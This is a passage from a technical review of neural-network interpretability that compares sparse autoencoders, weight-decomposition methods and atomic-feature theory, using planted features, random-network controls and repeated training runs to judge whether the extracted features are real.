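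Two of the fifty attributes, size and furriness, are enough to show the difficulty. Let size be the direction (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bison (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bison, the activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). From this vector, the fact circuit reads a bison strength of 1 and the allergy circuit reads a furriness of 0.6.

We can write this vector as 1 bison, or as 0.8 size plus 0.6 furriness. If we include all three at the strengths the circuits read, the sum is (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the real vector. Halving every strength corrects the sum, but bison is then 0.5 and furriness 0.3, which don't match the strengths the circuits read. The fact circuit would then seem to get half its input from "bison" and the other half from the attributes.

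Choosing only one set of directions doesn't help much, because it simplifies only part of the graph. If the dictionary contains only animals, the allergy circuit has small connections to as many as a thousand entries. If it contains only attributes, the fact circuit has connections to all fifty.

Some researchers object that attributes are the real units here, because an elephant is just its attributes. In this scheme, if an elephant and a rabbit had exactly the same attributes, the network couldn't represent them as different animals. One reply is that the animal directions have a special role in circuits that an arbitrary mixture of attributes doesn't. If that role didn't count, we could equally say that neurons are the only real units, since both animals and attributes are combinations of neurons.

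The reply seems right if "feature" means something the network uses. The example shows that one can accept linear, one-dimensional features and still reject the idea that activation vectors are sums of all of them, though it doesn't show that real networks are like this. For a network like that, a better approach would be to find the circuits first and then see which directions they read.

### Checking behaviour case by case

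A grouping of inputs can be useful even if the network doesn't use it in its computation. Suppose the network uses colour and shape, while an SAE finds "blue square" and the other three combinations. If the network treats all images of the same combination alike, a researcher can test a few images of each combination instead of every possible image. Software testers similarly divide a program's inputs into classes that should produce the same behaviour, then test examples from each.

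On this view, researchers can reasonably use "feature" for an individual memorised input, a group of inputs or a basic quantity in the computation. The individual input may sometimes be the right level. For example, a network can't work out a celebrity's date of birth from general principles, so it probably has to memorise the date.

Basic quantities can also be very hard to identify, even in a toy network. One such network does modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. Researchers first described one of its layers as multiplying sines and cosines, which was useful even though it didn't explain how the layer multiplies them. A later hypothesis was that the layer approximates two squares and subtracts one from the other, since (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4 = xy. Further work found that it approximates an integral that gives the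 right answer.

Williams and colleagues defend a broader pluralism and reject what they call the "One True Decomposition". In biology, a neuron's firing can be one step in a larger mechanism and can itself be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. They therefore question whether feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one concept into several narrower ones, is necessarily a failure. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

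That is a reasonable standard, but a grouping that meets it on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. Suppose a later neuron adds 2 for blue, 0 for red, 3 for a square and 1 for a circle, and the data contain no blue circles. The three available groups give outputs of 5 for blue squares, 3 for red squares and 1 for red circles. These values are accurate but don't predict the output for blue circles. Treating colour and shape as separate features correctly predicts an output of 3. Case-by-case checking therefore works best when we know that future inputs will fall into the groups we have tested.

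### Decomposing the weights

If activation vectors contain too little information about how the network uses them, researchers could decompose the weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this with a method called VPD. It writes each table of weights W as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part, or subcomponent, takes the activation vector's score along one direction, v, and outputs another direction, u, scaled by that score. A leftover term makes up any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights.

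This avoids the double counting in the bison example, because the parts have to add up to the weights, not the activation vector. Suppose a layer has two outputs, one for facts about bison and one for allergies. One subcomponent can read the bison direction and write to the first output, while another reads furriness and writes to the second. But the same weights are also the sum of a subcomponent that reads size and writes to the first output and one that reads furriness and writes to both, so adding up to the weights isn't enough to choose between these descriptions.

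VPD also requires that as few subcomponents as possible matter for any input. If a text calls only for a fact about bison, the first description needs one subcomponent and the second needs both, so VPD would tend to produce the first. To decide which subcomponents matter, a second network gives each one an importance between 0 and 1 for every position in the text. If a subcomponent has an importance of 0.3, the output should stay nearly the same at any strength from 30% to 100%. During training, some strengths are random and an adversary chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

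The output has to stay roughly the same under every permitted combination of strengths, because removing all the unimportant subcomponents together is too easy a test. A decomposition with a separate subcomponent for every training text, much like an SAE with an entry for every activation vector, would pass that test, but turning some of the other subcomponents back on would usually ruin the output.

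Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. When the researchers made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In contrast, transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation with a sparse dictionary, used more entries as their dictionaries grew. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting, at least in small models.

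The decomposition is still far from exact. Keeping only the important subcomponents raised the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, about what the original model had after 8% to 12% of its training. An adversary searching for harmful combinations of unimportant subcomponents produced a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original predictions of 0.83 with 20 steps and 25.3 with 160. Some subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant can therefore severely distort the output in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, since an adversary can exploit random noise, but they don't know how much is enough. They also lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

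Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, aim to make this approach practical for larger models by decomposing only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaving everything else to one large catch-all component. They extracted the part of a four-block language model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, using about 7% of the computation of the published full decomposition. They also removed and rewired memorised sequences in a 12-block model, with negligible effects on other text.

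In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decompose weights and activations together. They consider weight decompositions non-unique without further constraints, so they tie each component to the activation features it reads or writes. This helps with scale, and they tested the method on Qwen-3-8B, which is over a hundred times the size of the model Bushnaq and colleagues used. But it could bring back the original problem, because if the activation features are combinations such as "red square", the weight components may inherit them.

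Weight-based methods also depend on data. VPD measures importance on particular texts. A commenter on the Apollo Research post observed that even if we find the weights a classifier uses to distinguish A from B, we can't judge whether it is safe unless we know what A and B are.

### Criteria that both sides could accept

People who look for the network's own features and people who accept any useful grouping could agree on some minimum requirements. A concept should carry information about the property its label names. Tests should also show that the network causally uses the concept, including on inputs the researchers didn't use to find it.

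Pluralists could stop there and choose among the remaining descriptions to suit their purpose. Someone who claims to have found the network's own features must also show that later computations use these quantities and that describing the network in terms of them is simpler than the alternatives. Bushnaq and colleagues would add that components that are unimportant for an input must stay harmless in any realistic combination. But they acknowledge that calling the result the network's true mechanisms assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

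The two sides would disagree about the "goldfinch" direction, (0.6, 0.8). It describes every photograph in which feathers and beaks have strengths in the ratio 3 to 4. If a photograph shows a beak of strength 4 but the feathers are hidden, the activation vector is (0, 4). Its score along the goldfinch direction is 3.2, and the reconstruction is (1.92, 2.56). Under this explanation, a neuron that reads only feathers should receive 1.92, but it receives 0. A pluralist who only needs to describe photographs of whole birds could keep the concept, while someone who wants the network's own features would have to split it in two.

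## Tests where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so we can't look up whether "goldfinch" is one feature or two. Researchers therefore also test extraction methods in cases where they know the answer. Sometimes they plant the features themselves and check whether a method finds them. Sometimes they use an untrained network or random directions and check whether the results still look meaningful.

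### Planted features

Elhage and colleagues set the pattern with the toy networks described earlier. Each network received a list x of feature strengths that the researchers had generated, compressed it with a table of weights W, and tried to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Because the researchers had chosen the features, they could read from W how the network stored each one. They wanted to understand superposition, but a similar design can test extraction methods. A researcher chooses a set of directions, adds up a few at a time to make artificial activation vectors, trains an SAE on those vectors alone, and compares the directions it learns with the chosen ones. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between a chosen direction and the closest learned one, which is 1 for a perfect match.

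SAEs can pass this test. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports near-perfect recovery in one such set-up, provided the SAE had enough entries and the sparsity penalty was neither too weak nor too strong.

### Too few active concepts

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied what happens when an SAE may use fewer concepts per input than there are active features. They planted five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and made one of them, the shared feature, tend to appear alongside each of the others. An SAE with an average of two active concepts learned all five correctly. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but limited it to an average of 1.8 active concepts. Training moved it away from that solution, and the entries for the other four features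 each absorbed some of the shared feature's direction. When the shared feature tended to be absent when the others were present, their entries absorbed some of the opposite direction. In a language model, an entry for "French poetry" might therefore include a little of the opposite of the "Harry Potter" direction, if the two topics rarely appear together.

A small calculation shows why training does this. Suppose "beak" is the direction (1, 0), "feathers" is (0, 1), each has strength 1 when present, and the SAE may use one entry per input. Both features appear in 60% of inputs, only the beak in 20% and only the feathers in 20%. With the correct directions, the SAE has to omit one feature whenever both are present, which gives a squared error of 1 on those inputs and 0.6 on average. If the feathers entry is tilted to (0.6, 0.8), it rebuilds (1, 1) with an error of 0.04, while the error for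 feathers alone rises from 0 to 0.36. The average is then 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.36, or about 0.1, so the wrong dictionary has about a sixth of the correct one's error.

The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 features in 100 dimensions, 11 of them active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active concepts learned mixtures of features and had an error of 2.73, while an SAE with the right directions and the same limit had an error of 4.88. Anyone comparing SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, as most papers do, would therefore reject the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error.

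Raising the limit later in training doesn't fully correct the entries. An SAE raised from 2 active concepts to the correct 11 kept many wrong entries, but one lowered from 20 to 11 recovered. In real networks the correct number is unknown, so the researchers estimated it by measuring how much entries overlap, since mixed entries overlap more with each other. They found that SAEs on two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, need about 200 active concepts. Classifiers that used a few SAE entries also worked best near that number. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. The estimate is rough, since overlap in one Gemma layer barely changed over a wide range of active concept counts, but it is decent evidence that many SAEs are too sparse.

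### Absorbed and composed features

The pressure towards sparsity can also distort hierarchical features. Suppose "bird" is (1, 0) and what distinguishes goldfinches from other birds is (0, 1). Every goldfinch is a bird, so a goldfinch gives (1, 1), which takes two entries to rebuild. An SAE needs only one if its goldfinch entry points along (1, 1). Its "bird" entry is then inactive for goldfinches but still responds to other birds. This is feature absorption, which *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes as systematic gaps in a general entry. The label "bird" would look right in most examples, but anyone using the entry to detect birds would miss every goldfinch.

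Features without a hierarchy can be merged too. The forum post *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* argued that the sparsity penalty may favour common combinations over the individual features. If "red" is (1, 0) and "triangle" is (0, 1), a single "red triangle" entry along (0.71, 0.71) rebuilds the vector for a red triangle exactly and has a lower penalty than two separate entries, as with the blue squares earlier. But the cosine between "red triangle" and "red" is 0.71, and a common rule counts a feature as recovered only above 0.8. By that rule, a dictionary made only of such pairs could rebuild every picture perfectly and still recover no features.

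In small toy models, SAEs can learn pairs of features instead of the individual features. In one experiment, there were two sets of two features, and each input combined one feature from each set. Most of the SAEs learned the four combinations instead of the four features, and changing the learning rate and the sparsity penalty didn't reliably prevent this.

### Recovery rates in larger tests

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave four kinds of SAE the right number of entries and the right level of sparsity. When all the features were equally common, three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one of these found only 3. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for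 every input, recovered 99.9% of them.

When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real networks, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The layer is so crowded that, by the rough k² log m rule from earlier, reading the features with plain weighted sums would take thousands of dimensions, not 100. But TopK's near-perfect result with equally common features shows that the vectors can contain enough information to find the directions. A fairly good reconstruction score doesn't show whether an SAE has found them.

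The benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is less crowded and more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some are correlated, and about two-thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can appear only with its more general parent. The SAEs have only 4,096 entries, because SAEs for language models are probably also too small to hold every feature. Each entry gets an F1 score, which combines how often it is right when active with how many of its matching feature's appearances it detects. The best kind of SAE scored about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples scored 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so most of the information the SAEs missed was in the activation vectors.

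The SAE that reconstructed best was among the worst at finding features. It uses matching pursuit, which picks one entry at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. As the planted directions overlapped more, it reconstructed better but recovered the directions less well, so it was evidently exploiting accidental overlaps. Nelson and colleagues found that a more elaborate encoder made separately trained SAEs agree more on artificial data, but these results show that such an encoder can also make an SAE worse at finding the planted features.

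We can't average these rates into one figure for how well SAEs work. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that they come from different generators, SAE designs and rules for matching directions. TopK's rate fell from 99.9% to 43% only because some features became rarer.

Planted features can also be used to check the indirect scores that researchers use on real networks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six of these scores. Two, which measure how removing SAE entries affects small classifiers, failed badly. When 500 entries were removed, both scores fell as the SAE received more training. One was also negatively correlated with true quality when many entries were removed. The most reliable score measured how well a few entries could classify text across 113 datasets, but even it was poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Automated interpretability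 scores couldn't be checked against planted features, because an artificial direction has no meaning to describe.

### A language model with known units

Artificial vectors lack the complexity of language. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead built a small language model whose units would be easy to identify and trained it on children's stories. Each of its five layers has a part with 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 can be active at a time. Each active neuron adds a fixed direction, scaled by its activation, to that part's output. The output is therefore the kind of sparse sum that an SAE assumes.

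The neurons are much easier to interpret than ordinary ones. A language model that read a description of a neuron correctly predicted whether it would be active on new text 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss. The neurons also affect the output in understandable ways. Eleven of them were enough for the model to complete "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat" almost as confidently as usual, and reversing and amplifying a hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely.

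The researchers then trained an SAE on one layer's output, with the correct number of entries and the correct sparsity. Its normalised error was only 0.038, but the average cosine between a neuron's true direction and the SAE's closest match was 0.465. An equal blend of four or five perpendicular directions would have about the same cosine with each of them. Random guesses would score about 0.24 if the directions were spread evenly. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, reached 0.709 with an error of 0.01. It did better than the SAE in every variant the researchers tried, including those whose rule for choosing active entries differed from the model's own.

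This strongly supports the previous section's argument that activation vectors alone contain too little information about the computation. But 0.709 is about what an equal blend of two perpendicular directions would score, so the transcoder's directions were also far from exact.

The researchers also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the same model's sparse layer. Each ordinary neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings. This is some evidence that superposition, or squeezing many features into fewer neurons, produces polysemantic neurons, though the ordinary layer was trained only to copy the sparse layer, not to predict text.

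### Networks that have learned nothing

If a method produces equally convincing concepts from a network that has learned nothing, the concepts can't be evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues applied this check to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with random weights. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

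Each SAE was scored on 100 of its entries. A language model described each entry based on texts that activated it. A language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other texts had activated the entry. For the largest model tested, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models.

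A random network hasn't learned anything, but it usually turns the same word into similar activation vectors, so an SAE can find an entry for "river" that is easy to describe and accurate. In the terms of the previous section, this is a feature of the activations but not of any learned computation. Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct words activated each entry and found that entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, while those in random models still responded mostly to one or a few.

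The researchers conclude only that a high average interpretability score isn't enough to show that an SAE has found learned features, not that SAEs fail on trained networks. This conclusion seems right, and the word measure suggests that trained networks do contain something more abstract for SAEs to find.

### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding parts of them at random values. In the mildest version, each direction could turn by at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point. The table gives results for one kind of SAE, BatchTopK, with 160 active entries. Probing measures how well a single entry identifies a property such as the language of a text, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether swapping entries changes one fact about a subject without changing others.

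| What stays random | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions, within 37 degrees | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions, completely | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The mildest version had an interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. The researchers see this as a criticism of the scores rather than a judgment on SAEs.

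The mildest version, however, still leaves a lot of room for learning. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but turning it by 37 degrees can raise its cosine with that feature to about 0.6. The completely random directions are a cleaner control, and they lose about half the variance explained and a good part of the editing score. Their probing score falls by only 0.05, probably because almost any property will match some of the 73,728 entries by chance.

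Random directions can also produce geometric patterns that appear to reflect how concepts are related. One study reported that the concepts in a category form the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron, and that concepts in a hierarchy are perpendicular in a specific way. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with random concepts in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* and got the same shapes. Even concepts with opposite meanings were perpendicular in the way that was supposed to indicate a hierarchy.

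They trace this to whitening, which rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. In a space with many dimensions, this makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. Polytopes are also easy to find, since any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron. The original concepts may still have a meaningful geometry, but these patterns aren't evidence for it.

### Knockoffs

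When an SAE has tens of thousands of entries, some will match a chosen label by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial decoy variables. Each entry's knockoff has the same correlations with the other entries but adds no information about the label beyond what the real entries provide. A classifier then receives both the entries and their knockoffs. An entry's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight, so an entry that is no more useful than its knockoff is as likely to score below zero as above.

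This makes it possible to estimate how many discoveries are false. To keep the expected share below 10%, the method chooses the lowest threshold t for which

(1 + number of entries with W ≤ −t) / (number of entries with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE entries in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, using 4,096 film review sentences labelled positive or negative. It selected 129 entries. At most 11 entries had equally large negative scores, because 12 would have given 13/129, just over the limit of 0.1.

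Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations goes too far. An entry for French names may be a real feature that has nothing to do with sentiment, and a test can miss weak associations. The guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs match the entries' distribution, but Enkhbayar generated them from bell curves, which are a poor match for quantities that are often zero. The test measures only how entries relate to labels, so the network could still never use a selected entry. Knockoffs are a good way to screen a long list of candidates before testing them by intervention.

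### Nonlinear methods with few concepts

None of these experiments tested a nonlinear method, such as the bird explainer or TraNCE, that compresses a trained network's layer into a few concepts. The nearest equivalent is the study by Locatello and colleagues, in which the random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. That isn't encouraging, but their models compressed images generated from known factors, not a classifier's activation vectors. Researchers tested whether the natural language autoencoders could reveal a motive that had been trained into a model. They knew the motive, so the test had a known answer, but they didn't know how the model represented it.

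Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by building a classifier whose score depends on five known quantities, training the bird explainer on it and comparing the concepts with those quantities. They could also train the explainer on a classifier with random weights. The explainer is trained to match whatever score the classifier produces, so it might match a meaningless score just as well. Researchers could then check the heatmaps to see whether its concepts still looked like parts of birds.

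### The experimenter's idea of a feature

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SAEs have their best chance of working on data with planted features, where the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a real network. Their argument is reasonable when the artificial data resemble real activations. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real network has or how strongly those features correlate or overlap, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

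The experimenter also decides what counts as the right answer. In the toy experiment with composed features, every input contained one feature from each set. Critics pointed out that nothing in the SAE's training data made the separate features more basic than the combinations. Another researcher could have generated the same vectors using the combinations as the true features, and would have marked the same SAEs correct. The sparse language model learned its units in training, but its designers had decided in advance that the units would be neurons, with eight active at a time.

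Nearly all of these tests also assume that a feature is a direction. A method that looked for clusters or curves would fail them, even if real networks store some features that way.

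## Repeating the extraction on real networks

In a real network, where nobody has planted features, researchers can still run an extraction twice and compare the results. If a method finds the features a layer contains, a second run should find them again. The second run can use a different random seed (which sets the SAE's starting weights), a larger dictionary or different data.

### Changing only the random seed

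Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 entries each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both. An algorithm then paired the entries one to one to maximize the average cosine between partners, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder weights. They counted an entry as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each pairing. The SAEs shared 42% of their entries. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 entries, the figure was 30%.

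The rule isn't especially strict, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of a typical run's entries had no match in any of the other eight runs. Some of these unmatched entries were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its assigned partner in another run responded to fragments of longer words, and the cosine between the two was only 0.10. A single run can therefore miss concepts that people would find meaningful.

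The result depends heavily on the type of SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of equal size on GPT-2 and found a match for 94% of entries. They used the older design, which penalises the total strength of the concepts, and a looser matching rule that compares only decoder directions and lets several entries share a partner.

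Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs more systematically in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their main experiment, they trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 entries, on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how often the entries of one SAE reappeared in the other 95. An entry reappears in another SAE if any decoder direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the entry's own. The table gives the share of entries that reappeared in at least 95% of runs (stable) and in at most 5% (unstable). JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each entry, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several levels of sparsity.

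| Type of SAE | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable SAE design explains the least variance. TopK is the least repeatable, yet it recovered far more planted features than the three other designs in tests by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues. We therefore can't choose between designs by repeatability alone. Longer training made TopK more repeatable, but the unstable share of its entries levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

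Stability can distinguish a trained network from a random one, which interpretability scores can fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, even though descriptions of the entries could still score well. This is good evidence that the stable entries reflect something the network learned in training.

### Which concepts recur

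The unstable entries matter less to the network's predictions. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much less.

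An entry can also fail to recur because runs divide up the same space differently. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another finds (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so none of the directions count as recurring. But both sets consist of three perpendicular directions that span the same three-dimensional space.

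Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The space that best summarised the unstable directions of one run summarised those of other runs almost as well. They then reproduced the effect with planted features, placing 80 in general positions in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the entries for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Those 20 were real by construction, so an unstable entry doesn't necessarily mean the layer contains nothing there.

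The finding about subspaces is weaker than it may sound, because the subspace is large. In GPT-2, the unstable directions effectively occupied about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. We can know that runs agree on a space of about 450 dimensions and still know very little about which features lie in it. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that every unstable entry arises this way.

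In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of stability that are visible in a single run. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70m with three seeds and measured each entry's crowding, which is its average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Crowded entries were more stable. They had expected the reverse, because a crowded region seems to leave more room for different choices. Given one stable and one unstable entry, crowding alone identified the stable one about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency.

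Lim and colleagues compared when the entries were active and ruled out that crowded entries seem stable merely because some direction in the other run happens to lie nearby. Stable entries and their matches responded to the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was 0.03 or less. The researchers note that this doesn't show that matched entries have the same causal role in the network.

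### Larger dictionaries

Researchers often see feature splitting when they enlarge a dictionary. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that a larger SAE replaced a single entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, with separate entries for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs of any size find *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be divided further).

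One test of completeness is to move entries from a larger SAE into a smaller one. When SAEs with 768 and 1,536 entries were compared on GPT-2 Small, 657 of the larger SAE's entries had no match in the smaller one, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all the unmatched entries to the smaller SAE reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information entirely, which feature splitting alone can't explain.

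To test whether SAE directions are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of an ordinary SAE, rewriting each as a sum of a few more basic directions. The meta-SAE had 2,304 basic directions and used about four for each of the 49,152 decoder directions it analysed. The sum for Albert Einstein included directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the basic directions in a sum, a language model picked the matching decoder direction from five options 73% of the time.

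This shows that many entries share components, but not that the network uses those components as its real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes them. Even an exact decomposition would not resolve the difficulty in the bison example, where one circuit reads the animal as a whole and another reads its furriness.

### More training data

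Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different numbers of activation vectors from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare these SAEs with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE, 2% of entries matched with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For an SAE with a penalty on total strength, 28%, 41% and 47% matched at the same token counts.

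Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the smaller sizes, so it stops improving long before the dictionary stabilizes. Pairing entries without a minimum cosine makes the agreement look much better. Even with 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed on the partner for two-thirds of the BatchTopK entries. But such partners can have little in common. For example, in the other type of SAE, an entry for cancer and other medical topics was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

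### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that such variation is compatible with a single set of underlying features, which they call atoms. They postulate an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every vector exactly equals a sum of at most K atom directions of length 1, each multiplied by a positive strength. The directions must also meet a stronger form of the spark condition. For any 2K directions and any weights, the weighted sum must be at least a fixed fraction as long as the vector of weights.

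From this they prove a uniqueness theorem, which they also checked with the proof assistant Lean. It applies when every set of K atoms occurs together on some inputs, in varied enough strengths. Any rival dictionary that describes all the vectors exactly and meets the same condition on its directions must then be larger or use more entries on some inputs. A rival with even one fewer entry must use at least 2K entries on some inputs. Hillar and Sommer's theorem compares only dictionaries of the same size.

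Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". The more varied the situations the person has to describe, the stronger the pressure to have separate words for trees and sidewalks.

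The theorem's assumption about combinations is very demanding. For example, if "goldfinch" and "bird" are both atoms, "goldfinch" can never occur with K − 1 atoms that don't include "bird". Real SAEs are also too small to hold every atom, and they don't rebuild vectors exactly.

The *recovery principle* deals with such imperfect dictionaries. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms beyond the m most common. A dictionary with m entries, the right sparsity and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible will approximately recover every atom for which

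pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a dictionary has four entries, the four commonest atoms have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and the probabilities of the rest add up to 0.1. If C is 3, the threshold is 0.3, so the dictionary must recover the three commonest atoms. For this theorem, not every combination has to occur, but each atom must sometimes appear without each of the others. A further version covers simple hierarchies of parent and child features, although it guarantees only that the SAE finds when each feature is active, not its exact direction.

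The number of atoms the theorem guarantees can be small. If an atom's probability falls with the square of its rank, that number grows only in proportion to the square root of m, so a dictionary with 32 times as many entries would have fewer than six times as many guaranteed atoms. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector. They matched decoder directions one to one, again with a cosine threshold of 0.7. In the 4,096-entry SAEs, 72.6% of entries for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching entries by when they were active instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common entries were more likely to persist, as the recovery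 principle predicts.

They also trained SAEs with 16,384 entries on five different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For PCA, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. But PCA is a weak baseline for this comparison because a small change in the data can rotate components of similar variance.

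The theory also predicts that general features that seem to vanish as a dictionary grows will return once it is large enough. Peng and colleagues tested this with words that begin with particular letters. In the 512-entry SAE for Gemini, the entry for "a" was active on 96% of the words beginning with "ab". At 2,048 entries, it was active on only 24%, because another entry was active on most of them instead. At 131,072 entries, the figure was 95%. For prefixes, cities and biological species, average recovery was best at one of the two largest sizes.

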